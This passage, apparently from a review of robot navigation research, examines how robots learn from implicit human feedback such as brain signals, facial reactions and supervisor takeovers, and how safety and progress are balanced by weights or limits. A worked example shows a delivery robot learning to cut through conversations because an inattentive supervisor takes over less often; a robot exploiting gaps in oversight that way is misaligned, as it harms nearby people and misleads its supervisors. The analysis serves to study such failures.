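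Decoding accuracy for ErrPs ranged from 46.0% to 72.9%, with a mean of about 56%, while accuracy for the active method, which used flickering squares, averaged 77%. Even so, Omer and colleagues report that the ErrP method completed more avoidance manoeuvres for nine of the ten people, for example 71% against 43% for one participant, because one correct ErrP is enough to start an automatic manoeuvre, whereas the active method needs three correct commands in a row. These completion rates appear to be calculated from decoding accuracy, not counted from successful drives, since each published rate for the active method is almost exactly the cube of the person's accuracy and each rate for ErrPs is within about two points of the accuracy itself.

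The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a decoder correctly classifies 70% of mistakes and 70% of correct actions, and the robot makes a mistake in one of every 20 actions. In 1,000 actions, the decoder catches 35 of the 50 mistakes and raises 285 false alarms, so only 11% of its alarms are real. A wheelchair that swerved at every alarm would be slow and possibly dangerous. The problem is milder in experiments because researchers program the robot to err often, in 20% to 35% of trials in most studies, according to Achanccaray and colleagues.

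### Learning how much room a person wants

*Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues, 2021), from the Swiss university EPFL, is the study most closely connected to courtesy. It left obstacle avoidance to a real robot arm's own controller and used brain signals to learn how widely each person wanted the arm to go around an obstacle. In the first of two experiments, eight people watched the arm swing past a wine glass. They held a joystick to keep the arm moving and released the joystick when they expected a collision. In the second, five more people did a similar task with several objects.

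The decoder estimates the probability p of an error response for each movement. Each movement counts as a demonstration of good behaviour with a weight of 1 − p, so one that alarmed the person has little influence. The program uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer from the weighted demonstrations which positions around the obstacle the person prefers, and adjusts the controller to match. The program needed fewer than five demonstrations to adapt.

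Here the signal provided information the program did not already have, since people differ in how close a pass they tolerate. People with less accurate decoders released the joystick more often while the robot was adapting, presumably because it had learned their preferences less well.

The feedback was not clearly implicit, because releasing the joystick is a deliberate signal and the researchers used the timing of the release to train the decoder. They point out that the accompanying brain rhythm is typical of noticing errors, not of moving a hand. But a robot that can read the joystick can already detect when the person was worried, so it is unclear how much the EEG adds.

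### Delay, calibration and attention

Batzianoulis and colleagues also measured how much harder decoding becomes when a robot moves continuously. When the program was told when the person had released the joystick, it classified 83% of movements correctly during live use. When it had to scan the whole movement without that information, accuracy fell to 70%. Most of the other experiments avoid this problem by making the robot act in separate steps. Akinola and colleagues allowed one action every 1.5 seconds, which limits a robot with 0.3-metre steps to 0.2 metres per second. Wang, Chen and Lin's robot moved about once every three seconds.

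Detection took another 0.76 seconds on average after the release of the joystick. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second would cover about three quarters of a metre in that time, so detection would often come too late to prevent a collision. The delay matters much less for training, because the program can link late feedback to the action that caused it, as long as it can identify that action.

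Calibration also takes time. Akinola and colleagues' sessions took 55 minutes per person, including 20 to collect the calibration data and 25 to give feedback. Omer and colleagues found that their decoder worked poorly on anyone but the person it was trained on. A shared decoder may still be possible. In the Korea University studies, each person's decoder was trained on data from the other 11 people in the dataset. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, and for nearly all 12 people the arm learned faster with a weight of 0.3 than with the sparse reward. However, all of them had done the same task with the same equipment, which is the easiest case for a shared decoder.

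Even after calibration, the quality of a person's signals varies over the day. Achanccaray and colleagues describe one experiment in which mental arithmetic weakened the ErrP, and another in which boredom weakened it while people accompanied a robot through a large virtual maze. Supervising a reliable robot is likely to be boring, so the signal may be weakest when the robot makes one of its rare mistakes.

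Evidence from robot arms applies only partly to mobile robots. The brain response probably carries over, since decoders have found it in people watching wheeled robots, arms and dots on a grid. The measured effects on safety are less likely to carry over, because the obstacles in these experiments stood still. A pedestrian may step aside or walk into the robot's path, so what counts as an error depends on guesses about what the pedestrian will do. The participants also sat still, and Vukelić and colleagues asked theirs to save blinking for the breaks where possible, which people crossing a busy lobby cannot do.

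Wearing electrodes is most plausible for people who use the robot for hours and cannot easily operate a joystick, such as some wheelchair users. Pedestrians who pass a delivery robot will not be wearing electrodes, so the robot has to learn from their visible behaviour or from a supervisor who takes over.

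## Human reactions and interventions as feedback

A camera on a delivery robot can record a pedestrian frowning or stepping aside, and a joystick can record when a supervisor takes over. Such behaviour is feedback only if it changes a reward or a label, for example if a program scores the robot's last move lower because a pedestrian broke stride. Some navigation networks instead take people's gait and body orientation as inputs, along with camera images and the robot's goal, and learn to reproduce recorded paths. In these networks, a pedestrian's stride helps the robot plan around that person but does not affect which paths count as good.

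### Reading rewards from faces

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-stage method for learning from facial reactions. The first stage uses a task with known rewards to train a network to match reactions to rewards. In the second, people watch a task whose rewards the program is not given, and the network estimates those rewards from their faces.

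In the first stage, 17 people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care. Nobody asked them to teach the taxi, and they knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions. Software extracted head movements and facial muscle activity from the video, and a network learned to convert these into probabilities for the three rewards. The network doesn't receive the taxi's position or what it hit, so the researchers could also try it on a different task.

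To learn the objects' rewards, the program keeps a probability for each of the six ways of assigning the three rewards to the three kinds of object. After each pick-up or crash, it multiplies each assignment's probability by the network's estimated probability of the reward that the assignment gives to that object, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxi hits a roadblock and the network estimates from the viewer's face a 20% chance that the reward was +6 and a 40% chance for each of the two losses. The probability that roadblocks are worth +6 falls from 33% to 20%, and a second identical reaction lowers it to 11%. The taxi always drives according to the most likely assignment.

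In a live test with ten new people, the taxi earned more than a randomly acting one in nine sessions. In seven, the most likely assignment at the end was one that leads to the best behaviour. Cui and colleagues ran these sessions informally in people's homes during the COVID-19 pandemic. The participants were unpaid friends, which may have weakened their reactions. Averaged over 14 people from the first stage, the network's scores also ranked eight recordings of a real robot arm sorting rubbish better than chance.

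The faces in the recordings were also ambiguous. Smiles were common but did not clearly go with either gains or losses, and reactions to losing $1 looked much like reactions to losing $5. A program that couldn't tell such reactions apart would struggle to distinguish a pavement robot that brushed someone's bag from one that hit their leg. Six of the researchers tried to rank the objects by watching the participants' faces, without knowing what the objects were. On average they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and only one did reliably better than chance.

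### Predicting how competent a robot looks

Unlike the taxi's viewers, who sat in front of a screen, the 60 participants in the SEAN Together dataset followed a robot in virtual reality as it guided them through a warehouse with obstacles and other pedestrians. The program paused at random moments so they could rate, from 1 to 5, how competent the robot was at navigating and how clear its intentions were. Data collection took months and produced 2,964 samples, each with a recording of the preceding eight seconds. Researchers still use the dataset, for example to evaluate a graph-based method in *STARS* (2026). The ratings are explicit feedback, but a robot could use a model that predicts them instead of stopping to ask people.

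Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, built such a model and used it to choose better behaviour. The model is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The researchers drew the diagram by hand because they had too little data to learn it reliably. In the diagram, perceived competence depends on how the robot's distance to the goal and its heading relative to the goal changed over the eight seconds, how far it turned in total, and which way it faced at the start.

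The program sorts the changes in distance into 10 typical patterns, the changes in heading into 11, and the other two properties into 4 ranges each. For each combination, the table gives the probability that a person would rate the robot 4 or 5. The model ignores facial features. For people outside its training data, it correctly predicted whether their competence ratings were high or low 83.5% of the time. The best earlier model, which did use facial features, was right 81.4% of the time. The two models are of different kinds, so this comparison does not isolate what facial features contribute.

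When the model predicts a low rating, the program searches for the smallest change that would raise the probability of a high rating above 90%. It first tries every change of one property by one step, then every change of two steps, and so on, altering the starting direction only if nothing else works. The first combination to pass 90% becomes the new behaviour. For example, if the robot is standing still and turning away from its goal, one step might make it keep its heading, and the next might also make it move slowly forward.

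The search skips combinations that occur five times or fewer in the training data, which is a low threshold. There are 10 × 11 × 4 × 4 = 1,760 possible combinations, so the dataset has fewer than two samples for each on average. If the table records the share of high ratings, a combination with six samples passes only when all six ratings were high. That would happen 12% of the time even if the true probability were 70%, so some behaviours may have been chosen by chance.

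#### What the new behaviour improved

Diehl and colleagues showed 80 people online overhead videos of the original and changed behaviour. Each person watched both versions of ten drives and rated how competent the follower would have found the robot. Half of the participants saw drives that the follower had rated low. These participants' average rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59, which the researchers describe as an 83% improvement. A percentage means little on a scale that starts at 1, but a gain of 1.6 points is large. The new average is still below 4, although the search required a 90% chance of a 4 or 5.

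The other half saw drives for which the model had wrongly predicted a low rating, and their average rating rose from 2.69 to 3.42. The followers had rated these robots 4 or 5, but online viewers rated the same behaviour below the middle of the scale. Diehl and colleagues suggest that the model can find problems that would bother an average user. Alternatively, people watching from above may judge the robots differently from people in the scene. De Heuvel and colleagues' comparison of headsets and videos raised the same concern.

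The researchers edited the videos so that the robot moved straight towards the goal while everyone else moved as before. No robot drove the new paths, so they did not measure collisions or arrivals. Their diagram leaves out walls and pedestrians, and in one of the 20 drives the new behaviour sent the robot towards a wall. The study is therefore good evidence that people prefer a robot that makes steady progress to one that stops or turns away, but it does not show whether the new behaviour is safe.

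Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues later ran a simplified version of the model on a real robot in corridors (*Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, 2026). Standard navigation software drove the robot, but whenever predicted competence fell below 50%, the model chose its speed and turning rate for one second at a time. Over ten runs of each kind, average predicted competence rose from 25% to 65% at corners and from 74% to 88% around obstacles. It fell from 93% to 81% on straight stretches, where the standard software already drove well.

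The model had agreed closely with the researchers' own labels on 57 recorded stretches (kappa = 0.88). But in the live runs it both chose the robot's movements and scored them, and no person rated the result. The averages cover only runs that reached the goal, with one exception that nearly did, so they cannot show whether the robot arrived more often. Liang and colleagues do not report a collision rate, and they saw the model drive the robot close to or towards walls.

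### Actions as evidence of preferences

People also reveal preferences through what they do. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in pizza-making rather than navigation. A robot arm fetched ingredients and a person assembled the pizza. Each person had a preference about the order of the ingredients or the number on the table at once. The program assumes that people act on the same preferences they want the robot to follow, so someone who adds cheese before sauce probably wants the robot to fetch the cheese first. Participants could also press buttons to approve or reject the robot's actions.

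In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the average error in the estimated preferences was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, 0.24 with people's actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. With 21 real people making three pizzas each, the error was 0.85 with both, 0.91 with actions alone and 1.01 with buttons alone, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A robot using these estimates would have chosen an action that conflicted with the person's preferences 33% of the time with actions alone, 36% with both and 47% with buttons alone. So actions were at least as informative as button presses, but the benefit of combining them is unproven outside simulation.

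The assumption of shared preferences is also harder to defend on a pavement. People walk much closer to their friends than they may want a robot to come, so a robot that copies those distances could get too close.

### Learning from takeovers

When a supervisor takes over, their commands are an explicit correction that shows what the robot should do. The decision to take over is also an implicit judgement that the robot was doing something wrong or was about to. HG-DAgger, an older method, trains the robot to copy the corrections but does not penalise its actions before the takeover.

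*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the human's decision to take over as the training signal. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, then trains the policy by reinforcement learning. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, whereas a car that avoids takeovers learns to stay out of such situations. The penalty also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to a takeover, by an amount that depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an action that guarantees a penalty ten steps later has a value of −0.90.

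The correction can therefore be clumsy, as long as its timing is informative. In simulated tests, a program acted as the supervisor and usually took over when its action had a clearly higher expected future reward than the robot's, according to a separate estimate. In one walking task, the supervisor's policy scored about 20 on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert. RLIF scored 103 and HG-DAgger 12, but RLIF scored only 19 when the takeovers were random. With a person supervising, a robot arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a 100% success rate. None of these tests involved navigation, though Luo and colleagues mention a 2020 navigation system that learned to avoid situations in which people had stopped the robot.

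RLIF's reward doesn't measure progress toward the goal. A robot that never moves gets 0 at every step, the best possible score, unless the supervisor also takes over when it takes too long. The balance between safety and progress therefore depends on how long the supervisor is willing to wait. A supervisor who steps in at the slightest risk but tolerates long waits could train the robot to stay still.

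#### Seven minutes of supervision

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained real mobile robots from scratch using both the supervisor's commands during a takeover and the commands the robot would have issued at the same moments. Their method, PVP4Real, trains the policy to copy the supervisor's commands. It also trains a value network to assign +1 to those commands and −1 to the robot's. For every step, with or without a takeover, the network also learns to match an action's value to the discounted value of the best next action, which spreads the values to uncorrected steps. Peng and colleagues regard uncorrected actions as acceptable but do not train the robot to copy them.

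A wheeled delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide using only colour and depth images. That robot and a four-legged one also learned to follow a person through an empty car park. Each task took about 7 minutes of human supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes. The baseline was a policy trained to copy a similar amount of human driving. The table shows successes in 20 trials of each corridor task.

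| Corridor task | Copying only | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight with no obstacles | 5 | 20 |
| Pass a static obstacle | 10 | 17 |
| Pass a moving person | 9 | 18 |
| Stop for a person who suddenly appears, then continue | 12 | 20 |

In the person-following task, the robot failed if it lost the person, came within 1 metre of them or fell more than 5 metres behind. The wheeled robot succeeded in 73 of 80 trials, compared with 53 for copying. The four-legged robot succeeded in all 100 trials, compared with 64 for copying.

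The improvement is far too large to be chance. But a corridor trial fails if the robot collides or gets stuck, and Peng and colleagues do not separate the two. They observed that the copying policy often got stuck facing a wall and made needless emergency stops, so much of the gain may be in making progress rather than in safety. The trials were also short, and a robot that passes each static obstacle 85% of the time would pass four in a row only 52% of the time. The robot in the trials also had no destination and only had to move forward along the corridor.

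The supervisor could prevent accidents during training, but the paper does not report how many collisions or takeovers occurred in the real sessions. The real-robot experiments also included no other method that learns from takeovers, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the −1 values and how much from correcting the robot in situations it had got itself into.

Supervising a learning robot takes constant attention, even if only for a few minutes. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a program to decide when to assist a learning robot arm and to provide most of the help. Compared with a method that relied on a human operator, this cut the human intervention rate from 54% to less than 1% and raised average success over five tasks from 84% to 90%. But a takeover started by a program no longer shows what a person thought of the robot's behaviour.

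### How the inference can fail

The timing of people's reactions varies. In Cui and colleagues' recordings, nods and frowns typically began about 1.5 seconds after an event. Reactions of all kinds were common from 2.8 seconds before an event, when people could see it coming, to 3.6 seconds after it. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers 6.4 metres in that time and may pass several people.

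Late takeovers do limited harm under RLIF. If the robot acts five times a second and the supervisor responds a second late, the penalty comes five steps after the mistake, but with γ = 0.99, 95% of it still carries back to the mistake. Harmless steps just before the mistake receive almost as much, so the program needs many takeovers to identify the cause. Delay may be worse for PVP4Real because it assigns a value of −1 to whatever the robot would have done during a takeover, and when the takeover is late, that action may be right.

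People also react to things unrelated to the robot. The taxi's first viewers sat in an isolated room with little else to look at, but a pedestrian who frowns may be reacting to bad news on a phone. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a robot in everyday use would first have to work out whether a reaction was relevant to its behaviour.

A nervous supervisor creates a different problem by stepping in too early. Nobody finds out whether the robot would have avoided the person by itself, and the program penalises a pass that may have been fine. The robot learns the supervisor's safety margin, which can be wider than the people it passes would want, so it may take longer routes or stop more often.

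Silence is the hardest signal to interpret because it can mean agreement or inattention, and reactions can also fade with familiarity. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) filmed 72 people playing six rounds of a video game with a small humanoid robot, which sometimes moved its spaceship to the player's side of the screen. People's faces were less expressive during these visits in the last two rounds than in the two before. In the last two rounds, the robot visited only once per round, after finishing its own side, which could also have affected reactions. But people also reacted less to the last visit of round four than to the first visit of round three. In a second dataset, 40 people became slightly less expressive over a session with a robot photographer. A program that counts fewer frowns as better behaviour could therefore rate a robot as improved when people had only got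 used to it.

An example with invented numbers shows how a robot can learn from a supervisor's inattention as if it were approval. Suppose a delivery robot can cut between two people who are talking or go around them. It receives −1 for a takeover, as in RLIF, and 0.5 for taking the shorter route between them. A supervisor who is watching takes over 80% of the time when the robot cuts through and never when it goes around. If the supervisor always watches, the average reward is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 for cutting through and 0 for going around, so the robot learns to go around.

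Now suppose the supervisor looks at a phone half the time. Takeovers follow only 40% of the cuts, so cutting through earns 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The robot learns to interrupt conversations, although the supervisor dislikes this as much as before. Collecting more data of the same kind would only estimate the misleading 0.1 more precisely. If a camera recorded when the supervisor was looking, the program could leave out the unwatched cases and recover the −0.3. The data still would not show whether a supervisor who watched and did nothing approved of the robot's choice or just didn't mind enough to reach for the joystick.

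## Setting the balance between safety and progress explicitly

In the delivery robot example, the reward for a shorter route and the penalty for a takeover were at least visible as separate numbers. When a network learns a single score for everything, nobody can tell from the score how much room the robot gave up to save time.

In an invented example, a robot can cross a lobby using one of two policies. With the fast policy, it earns 10 points for progress per trip and spends 4 seconds too close to people. With the wide policy, it earns 8 points and spends 1 second too close. A weighted sum scores each policy as its progress points minus w times the seconds spent too close to people.

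| Weight w | Fast policy | Wide policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 2/3 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

When the weight w is two thirds, the two policies score the same, although the fast one crowds people for four times as long as the wide one. The right weight also depends on the units. If an engineer doubles the reward for progress and leaves w at 1, the fast policy scores 16 and the wide one 15, so training switches to the fast policy.

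### Weights that people can change after training

One remedy keeps the weighted sum but makes the weights an input to the policy, as in the NAVER Labs system. De Heuvel and colleagues (2024) also had the network estimate the future reward for each objective separately, an approach called multi-objective reinforcement learning. In their system, the user divides a total weight of 1 among keeping a distance from a person, saving time and imitating a demonstrated path. The demonstrated path was a scripted loop around the person, not a user's own driving. Progress and collisions always keep their full weight. The robot receives 125 points per metre of progress and loses 1,000 for a collision, so one collision cancels the reward for 8 metres of progress.

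De Heuvel and colleagues tried 33 combinations of weights in simulated rooms with three boxes and a person standing between start and goal. The robot reached its goal without a collision in every run, compared with 97% of runs for a policy trained only on progress and collisions. With all the weight on distance, the robot's closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 metres, against 0.64 metres for the policy without preferences. But trips took longer, and the robot passed closer to the boxes, which they acknowledge raises the risk of a collision.

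A weight also works only if the robot can measure the quantity being weighted. When the researchers withheld the person's position, the policy could not tell the person from a box in the laser scan, and its smallest distance from the person at the highest distance weight fell to 0.52 metres.

Few users would know what a distance weight of 0.8 means. The system in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* derives the weights from preferences stated in ordinary language. A vision-language model describes the camera image, including the type of room, the objects and whether people are present. A language model turns the user's preference into a written rule for that kind of scene, which the user can read and edit. A second language model converts the scene description and the stored rules into four weights, for efficiency, speed, distance from people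 and distance from objects.

The researchers tested the system on a real robot, with five runs for each request.

| Place and request | Speed | Distance to people | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, none | 0.23 m/s | 1.01 m | 2.82 m |
| Office, keep away from people | 0.17 m/s | 1.25 m | 2.66 m |
| Kitchen, none | 0.24 m/s | 1.42 m | 3.26 m |
| Kitchen, keep away from people | 0.09 m/s | 2.01 m | 3.88 m |
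| Kitchen, be efficient | 0.09 m/s | 1.94 m | 2.96 m |
| Supermarket, none | 0.20 m/s | 0.94 m | 2.31 m |
| Supermarket, keep away from people | 0.12 m/s | 1.23 m | 3.28 m |

When asked to keep more distance, the robot stayed between 24 and 59 centimetres farther away and drove more slowly in all three places. Dividing path length by speed suggests that the kitchen trip took about 43 seconds instead of 14. The request for efficiency shortened the path by 9%, but the robot drove so slowly that the trip took about 33 seconds, which most users would probably not consider efficient. The paper gives no success or collision rates for these runs.

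The language models are also slow. Describing the scene takes 9.6 seconds and computing the weights takes another 3.3, while the robot keeps driving with the old weights. At its normal supermarket speed, it would cover 2.6 metres in that time, more than the whole route. If the vision-language model misses a person or reports one who isn't there, the weights change for the wrong reason.

### A learned reward with rules for obstacles and goals

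Another option is to learn only the part of the reward that is hard to write down. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Social Navigation from Positive and Negative Demonstrations and Rule-Based Specifications*, did this in a system called PioneeR. Someone drove a simulated robot with a keyboard, sometimes well and sometimes badly. The learned reward is high for situations and commands that resemble the good drives and low for those that resemble the bad ones. Two hand-written terms reward ending up near the goal and keeping clear of obstacles. The weights of the three terms change as the robot approaches its goal:

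| Position | Learned reward | Goal | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Halfway | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Ten times a second, a controller simulates 120 combinations of speed and turning rate for three seconds each and picks the one with the highest total score. The controller needs information about the future that a real robot lacks, so a small network learns to copy its choices from laser data.

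The obstacle term is one of three weighted terms, so the other two can outweigh it, although Kim and colleagues say that the rules maintain explicit safety margins. The term also uses average clearance, so a path with clearances of 2, 2 and 0.1 metres (an average of 1.37 metres) scores better than one that stays exactly 1 metre from everyone.

The main test used a simulated elevator with a door 1.8 metres wide. The robot boarded with two people while a third got out. The researchers ran 500 trials in each of two layouts and also removed one term at a time.

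| Reward | Success, layouts 1 and 2 | Time, layouts 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 99.4%, 99.6% | 12.2 s, 12.9 s |
| Without the learned reward | 83.0%, 79.8% | 13.6 s, 13.4 s |
| Without the goal rule | 99.4%, 99.4% | 15.7 s, 16.5 s |
| Without the obstacle rule | 94.8%, 98.8% | 11.6 s, 12.3 s |

The obstacle rule lengthened each trip by about 0.6 seconds and raised success by 4.6 percentage points in one layout and 0.8 in the other. The learned reward raised success more, by 16 and 20 points, apparently because it reflects something about getting through a busy doorway that the two rules leave out. Two existing methods succeeded in 65% to 79% of trials, but they do not learn from demonstrations, and PioneeR's demonstrations came from the same two layouts as the test. The small network did almost as well as the controller, at 98.0% and 100%. Kim and colleagues also ran it on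 a real robot that boarded elevators with people, but they do not report how many trials succeeded.

### A limit instead of a weight

In a weighted sum, enough progress can always pay for some danger. A limit on danger rules this out above a chosen level. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, give the standard form:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

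Here r_t is the reward for progress at step t, c_t is the safety cost at that step, and d is the limit. In the lobby, a limit of 2 seconds spent too close to people rules out the fast policy and leaves the wide one. Doubling the reward for progress doesn't change this. A limit of 4 seconds allows the fast policy, and the objective then gives no reward for making it any safer.

Most algorithms enforce the limit through a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which they adjust during training:

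$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\right)$$

where C is the average cost just measured and η sets the size of the adjustment. Take d = 2, η = 0.1 and λ = 0 at the start. Each round with the fast policy adds 0.2, so after four rounds λ is 0.8 and the wide policy has the better score. Each round with the wide policy then subtracts 0.1. At 0.6 the fast policy wins again for one round, and the cycle repeats with one fast round for every two wide ones. The average is exactly 2 seconds. A limit therefore still works through a weight, but the algorithm finds the weight and corrects it when the units change.

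The same example shows why a limit on expected cost does not guarantee that any single run will stay within it. A robot that used the fast policy on a third of its trips would meet the limit on average, but on each of those trips it would crowd people for twice as long as the limit allows. The average can also hide rare accidents. If 95 trips out of 100 have a cost of zero and the other five have a cost of 30 each, the mean is only 1.5. Li and colleagues argue that safety costs are often distributed this way, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to be in trouble for some time afterwards.

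#### Do limits give better control than weights?

In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a robot that follows one person through a simulated room with 39 others. The robot fails if it hits anything or falls more than 5 metres behind. One version had separate limits on following distance, closeness to other people and closeness to obstacles. The other added weighted penalties for the same three concerns to the reward.

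| Setting | Hit a person | Lost the target | Average following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits, safety first | 8.8% | 10.1% | 2.54 m |
| Limits, balanced | 10.7% | 5.8% | 2.35 m |
| Limits, following first | 14.2% | 3.2% | 2.23 m |
| Safety weight doubled | 12.8% | 7.7% | 2.28 m |
| Equal weights | 12.9% | 8.1% | 2.26 m |
| Following weight doubled | 15.4% | 8.7% | 2.26 m |

Changing the limits moved the robot's behaviour in the intended direction each time. Doubling the safety weight had almost no effect, and doubling the following weight worsened both following and safety. The balanced limits also gave the highest success rate, 78.1% compared with 71.6% for the best weighted version.

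The test somewhat favours limits, because both outer settings tightened one limit and loosened the other, while each weight test changed only one weight. Limits such as 3.2 and 4.0 cannot be read as distances in metres, because they are penalties added up over a run and multiplied by coefficients the engineers chose. Their behavioural meaning is therefore less direct than Gong and colleagues say.

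A limit that holds in training may not hold elsewhere. In simulation, the robot with balanced limits hit someone in 32.6% of runs when pedestrians walked in groups, which they had not done in training. A real robot with the same limits completed 7 of 10 runs. Gong and colleagues attribute the failures to perception errors and to a target who walked faster than the robot could drive.

Tighter limits do not always reduce success. In *CoopUQ* (2026), a study of several robots sharing a space with people, the tightest of three limits gave the highest success rate, but the average path grew from 11.35 to 11.98 metres. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) found that looser limits made trips faster and shorter but lowered success and caused more collisions. It recommends the lowest limit at which training still converges.

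A strict order of priorities, like the one behind SPLC's labels, avoids both weights and cost limits. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) compared such an order with a weighted sum for robots asked to take particular routes. The best weight depended on how strongly each step of the method steered the robot. A weight of 1 was best at one steering strength, but success with that weight fell to 55.6% at a higher strength. The strict order worked at every strength without retuning, though its average success was not significantly better than that of the best weight. With very large weights, success recovered only because the robot stopped following the requested preference, which cannot be seen from the success rate alone.

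### Inferring the limit from judgements

Engineers still have to define the safety cost, which can be as hard as writing a reward. Li and colleagues learn it from labels instead. For each pair of runs, the labels record which was safer and whether each was safe. The Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into costs. The safe-or-unsafe labels set the zero point, which the comparisons leave arbitrary, so safe runs should end up below zero and unsafe ones above it.

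The limit depends on the size of the costs, but the Bradley-Terry model mainly learns their order. Once an unsafe run has a cost of 3, the model already gives it a 95% probability of being unsafe, so training raises the cost little further, even if the run was a disaster. The average cost is then too low, so a dangerous policy appears to respect the limit. Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a margin, which they call a dead zone, from the cost of each unsafe run before calculating the probability. With a margin of 1, an unsafe run needs a cost of 4 to reach the same 95%.

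They tested this in Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark simulations. In the three navigation tasks below, a robot must reach a target, push an object or press a button while avoiding obstacles. Each cell gives the true safety cost, then the reward.

| Task and cost limit | True costs known | Learned with margin | Learned without margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7, 23.5 | 18.5, 23.4 | 27.0, 24.3 |
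| Push, 35 | 36.2, 4.8 | 34.9, 3.2 | 41.9, 4.1 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3, 9.0 | 37.5, 8.7 | 50.8, 9.0 |

The policy exceeded the limit by 20% to 35% without the margin. Adding the margin kept the average cost within all three limits with little loss of reward, except in the pushing task, where the reward was a third lower than with known costs. The size of the margin must also be tuned, since a margin of 2 made the robot too cautious. The method assumes that the labels are correct. Its other robot tests were simulations of walking machines and highway driving, so there is no evidence yet from robots among real pedestrians.

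### Safe skills from people with different goals

People who want a robot to go to different places may still agree on what is dangerous. Lin and Brown (2026) try to extract this shared part in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They model each person's reward as a personal term plus a shared penalty for unsafe actions. If the penalty is large enough, everyone prefers every safe run to every unsafe one, and Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited data will also score every safe run above every unsafe one.

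The model also learns where the majority wants the robot to go. Suppose most of the labels come from people who want the robot in the kitchen, and the new task is to reach the library. Adding the learned reward to the new task's reward then pulls the robot towards the kitchen. Lin and Brown point out that a small weight on the learned reward leaves the robot unsafe, while a large one makes it do the new task badly.

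Their method combines behaviours instead of rewards. A network sorts the preferences into groups with apparently similar goals and learns a low-level policy, or skill, for each group. A separate policy then chooses among the skills to maximise the new task's reward. That reward does not measure safety, but every skill is learned from the preferences of people who avoid danger, so combinations of skills should be mostly safe too.

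All six robot tests were benchmark simulations without pedestrians, and a program generated the labels. Reward is measured relative to a method given the true safety penalty, and safety cost is measured relative to a policy trained only on the task.

| Method | Average reward | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Safe skills, two versions | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |

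The skills did better on average, but the weighted sum had zero safety cost and a higher reward in two of the six tasks. In Reach, where the goals are places, one version of the skills had a higher safety cost than the weighted sum (0.17 against 0.10). The skills have a clearer advantage when the labels are unbalanced. When one group supplied ten times as many labels as the others, average reward and safety cost barely changed for the skills, while the weighted sum got worse by at least 0.1.

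Wrong labels are more worrying. As Lin and Brown flipped more labels at random, safety got worse but task performance hardly changed, so someone who checked only whether the robot reached its goals would not notice the decline.

### Different uses for successful and failed drives

HALO's reward model learned from unsafe drives as well as careful ones. But a policy trained on crashes can learn to imitate the actions that caused them. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, used IQL to estimate future reward from both successful and failed drives, but their policy imitated only the successful ones.

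The crashes still influence the policy through the weights that IQL gives to recorded actions. If a successful drive squeezed through a gap where other drives crashed, the crashes lower the estimated value of entering the gap, so the policy still copies the drive but gives less weight to its risky actions. An action rated 1 point below average gets a weight of 0.37, while one rated half a point above average gets 1.65.

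The researchers tested four ways of using the recordings in three simulated rooms with fixed obstacles.

| Training | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful drives | 82.2% | 13.1% | 4.7% |
| IQL, successful drives only | 83.3% | 12.3% | 4.4% |
| IQL, all drives mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| IQL, separate roles | 85.3% | 10.9% | 3.8% |

The policy trained with separate roles did best on all three measures, and simple mixing had the lowest success rate and the most collisions. This ranking fits the argument, but a gain of 3 percentage points over imitation could be chance with 50 tasks per room and three trials of each. On two real robots, the policy trained with separate roles completed routes on which the others crashed or got stuck, and it avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly. Wang and colleagues give only example trajectories for these runs,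 not success rates.

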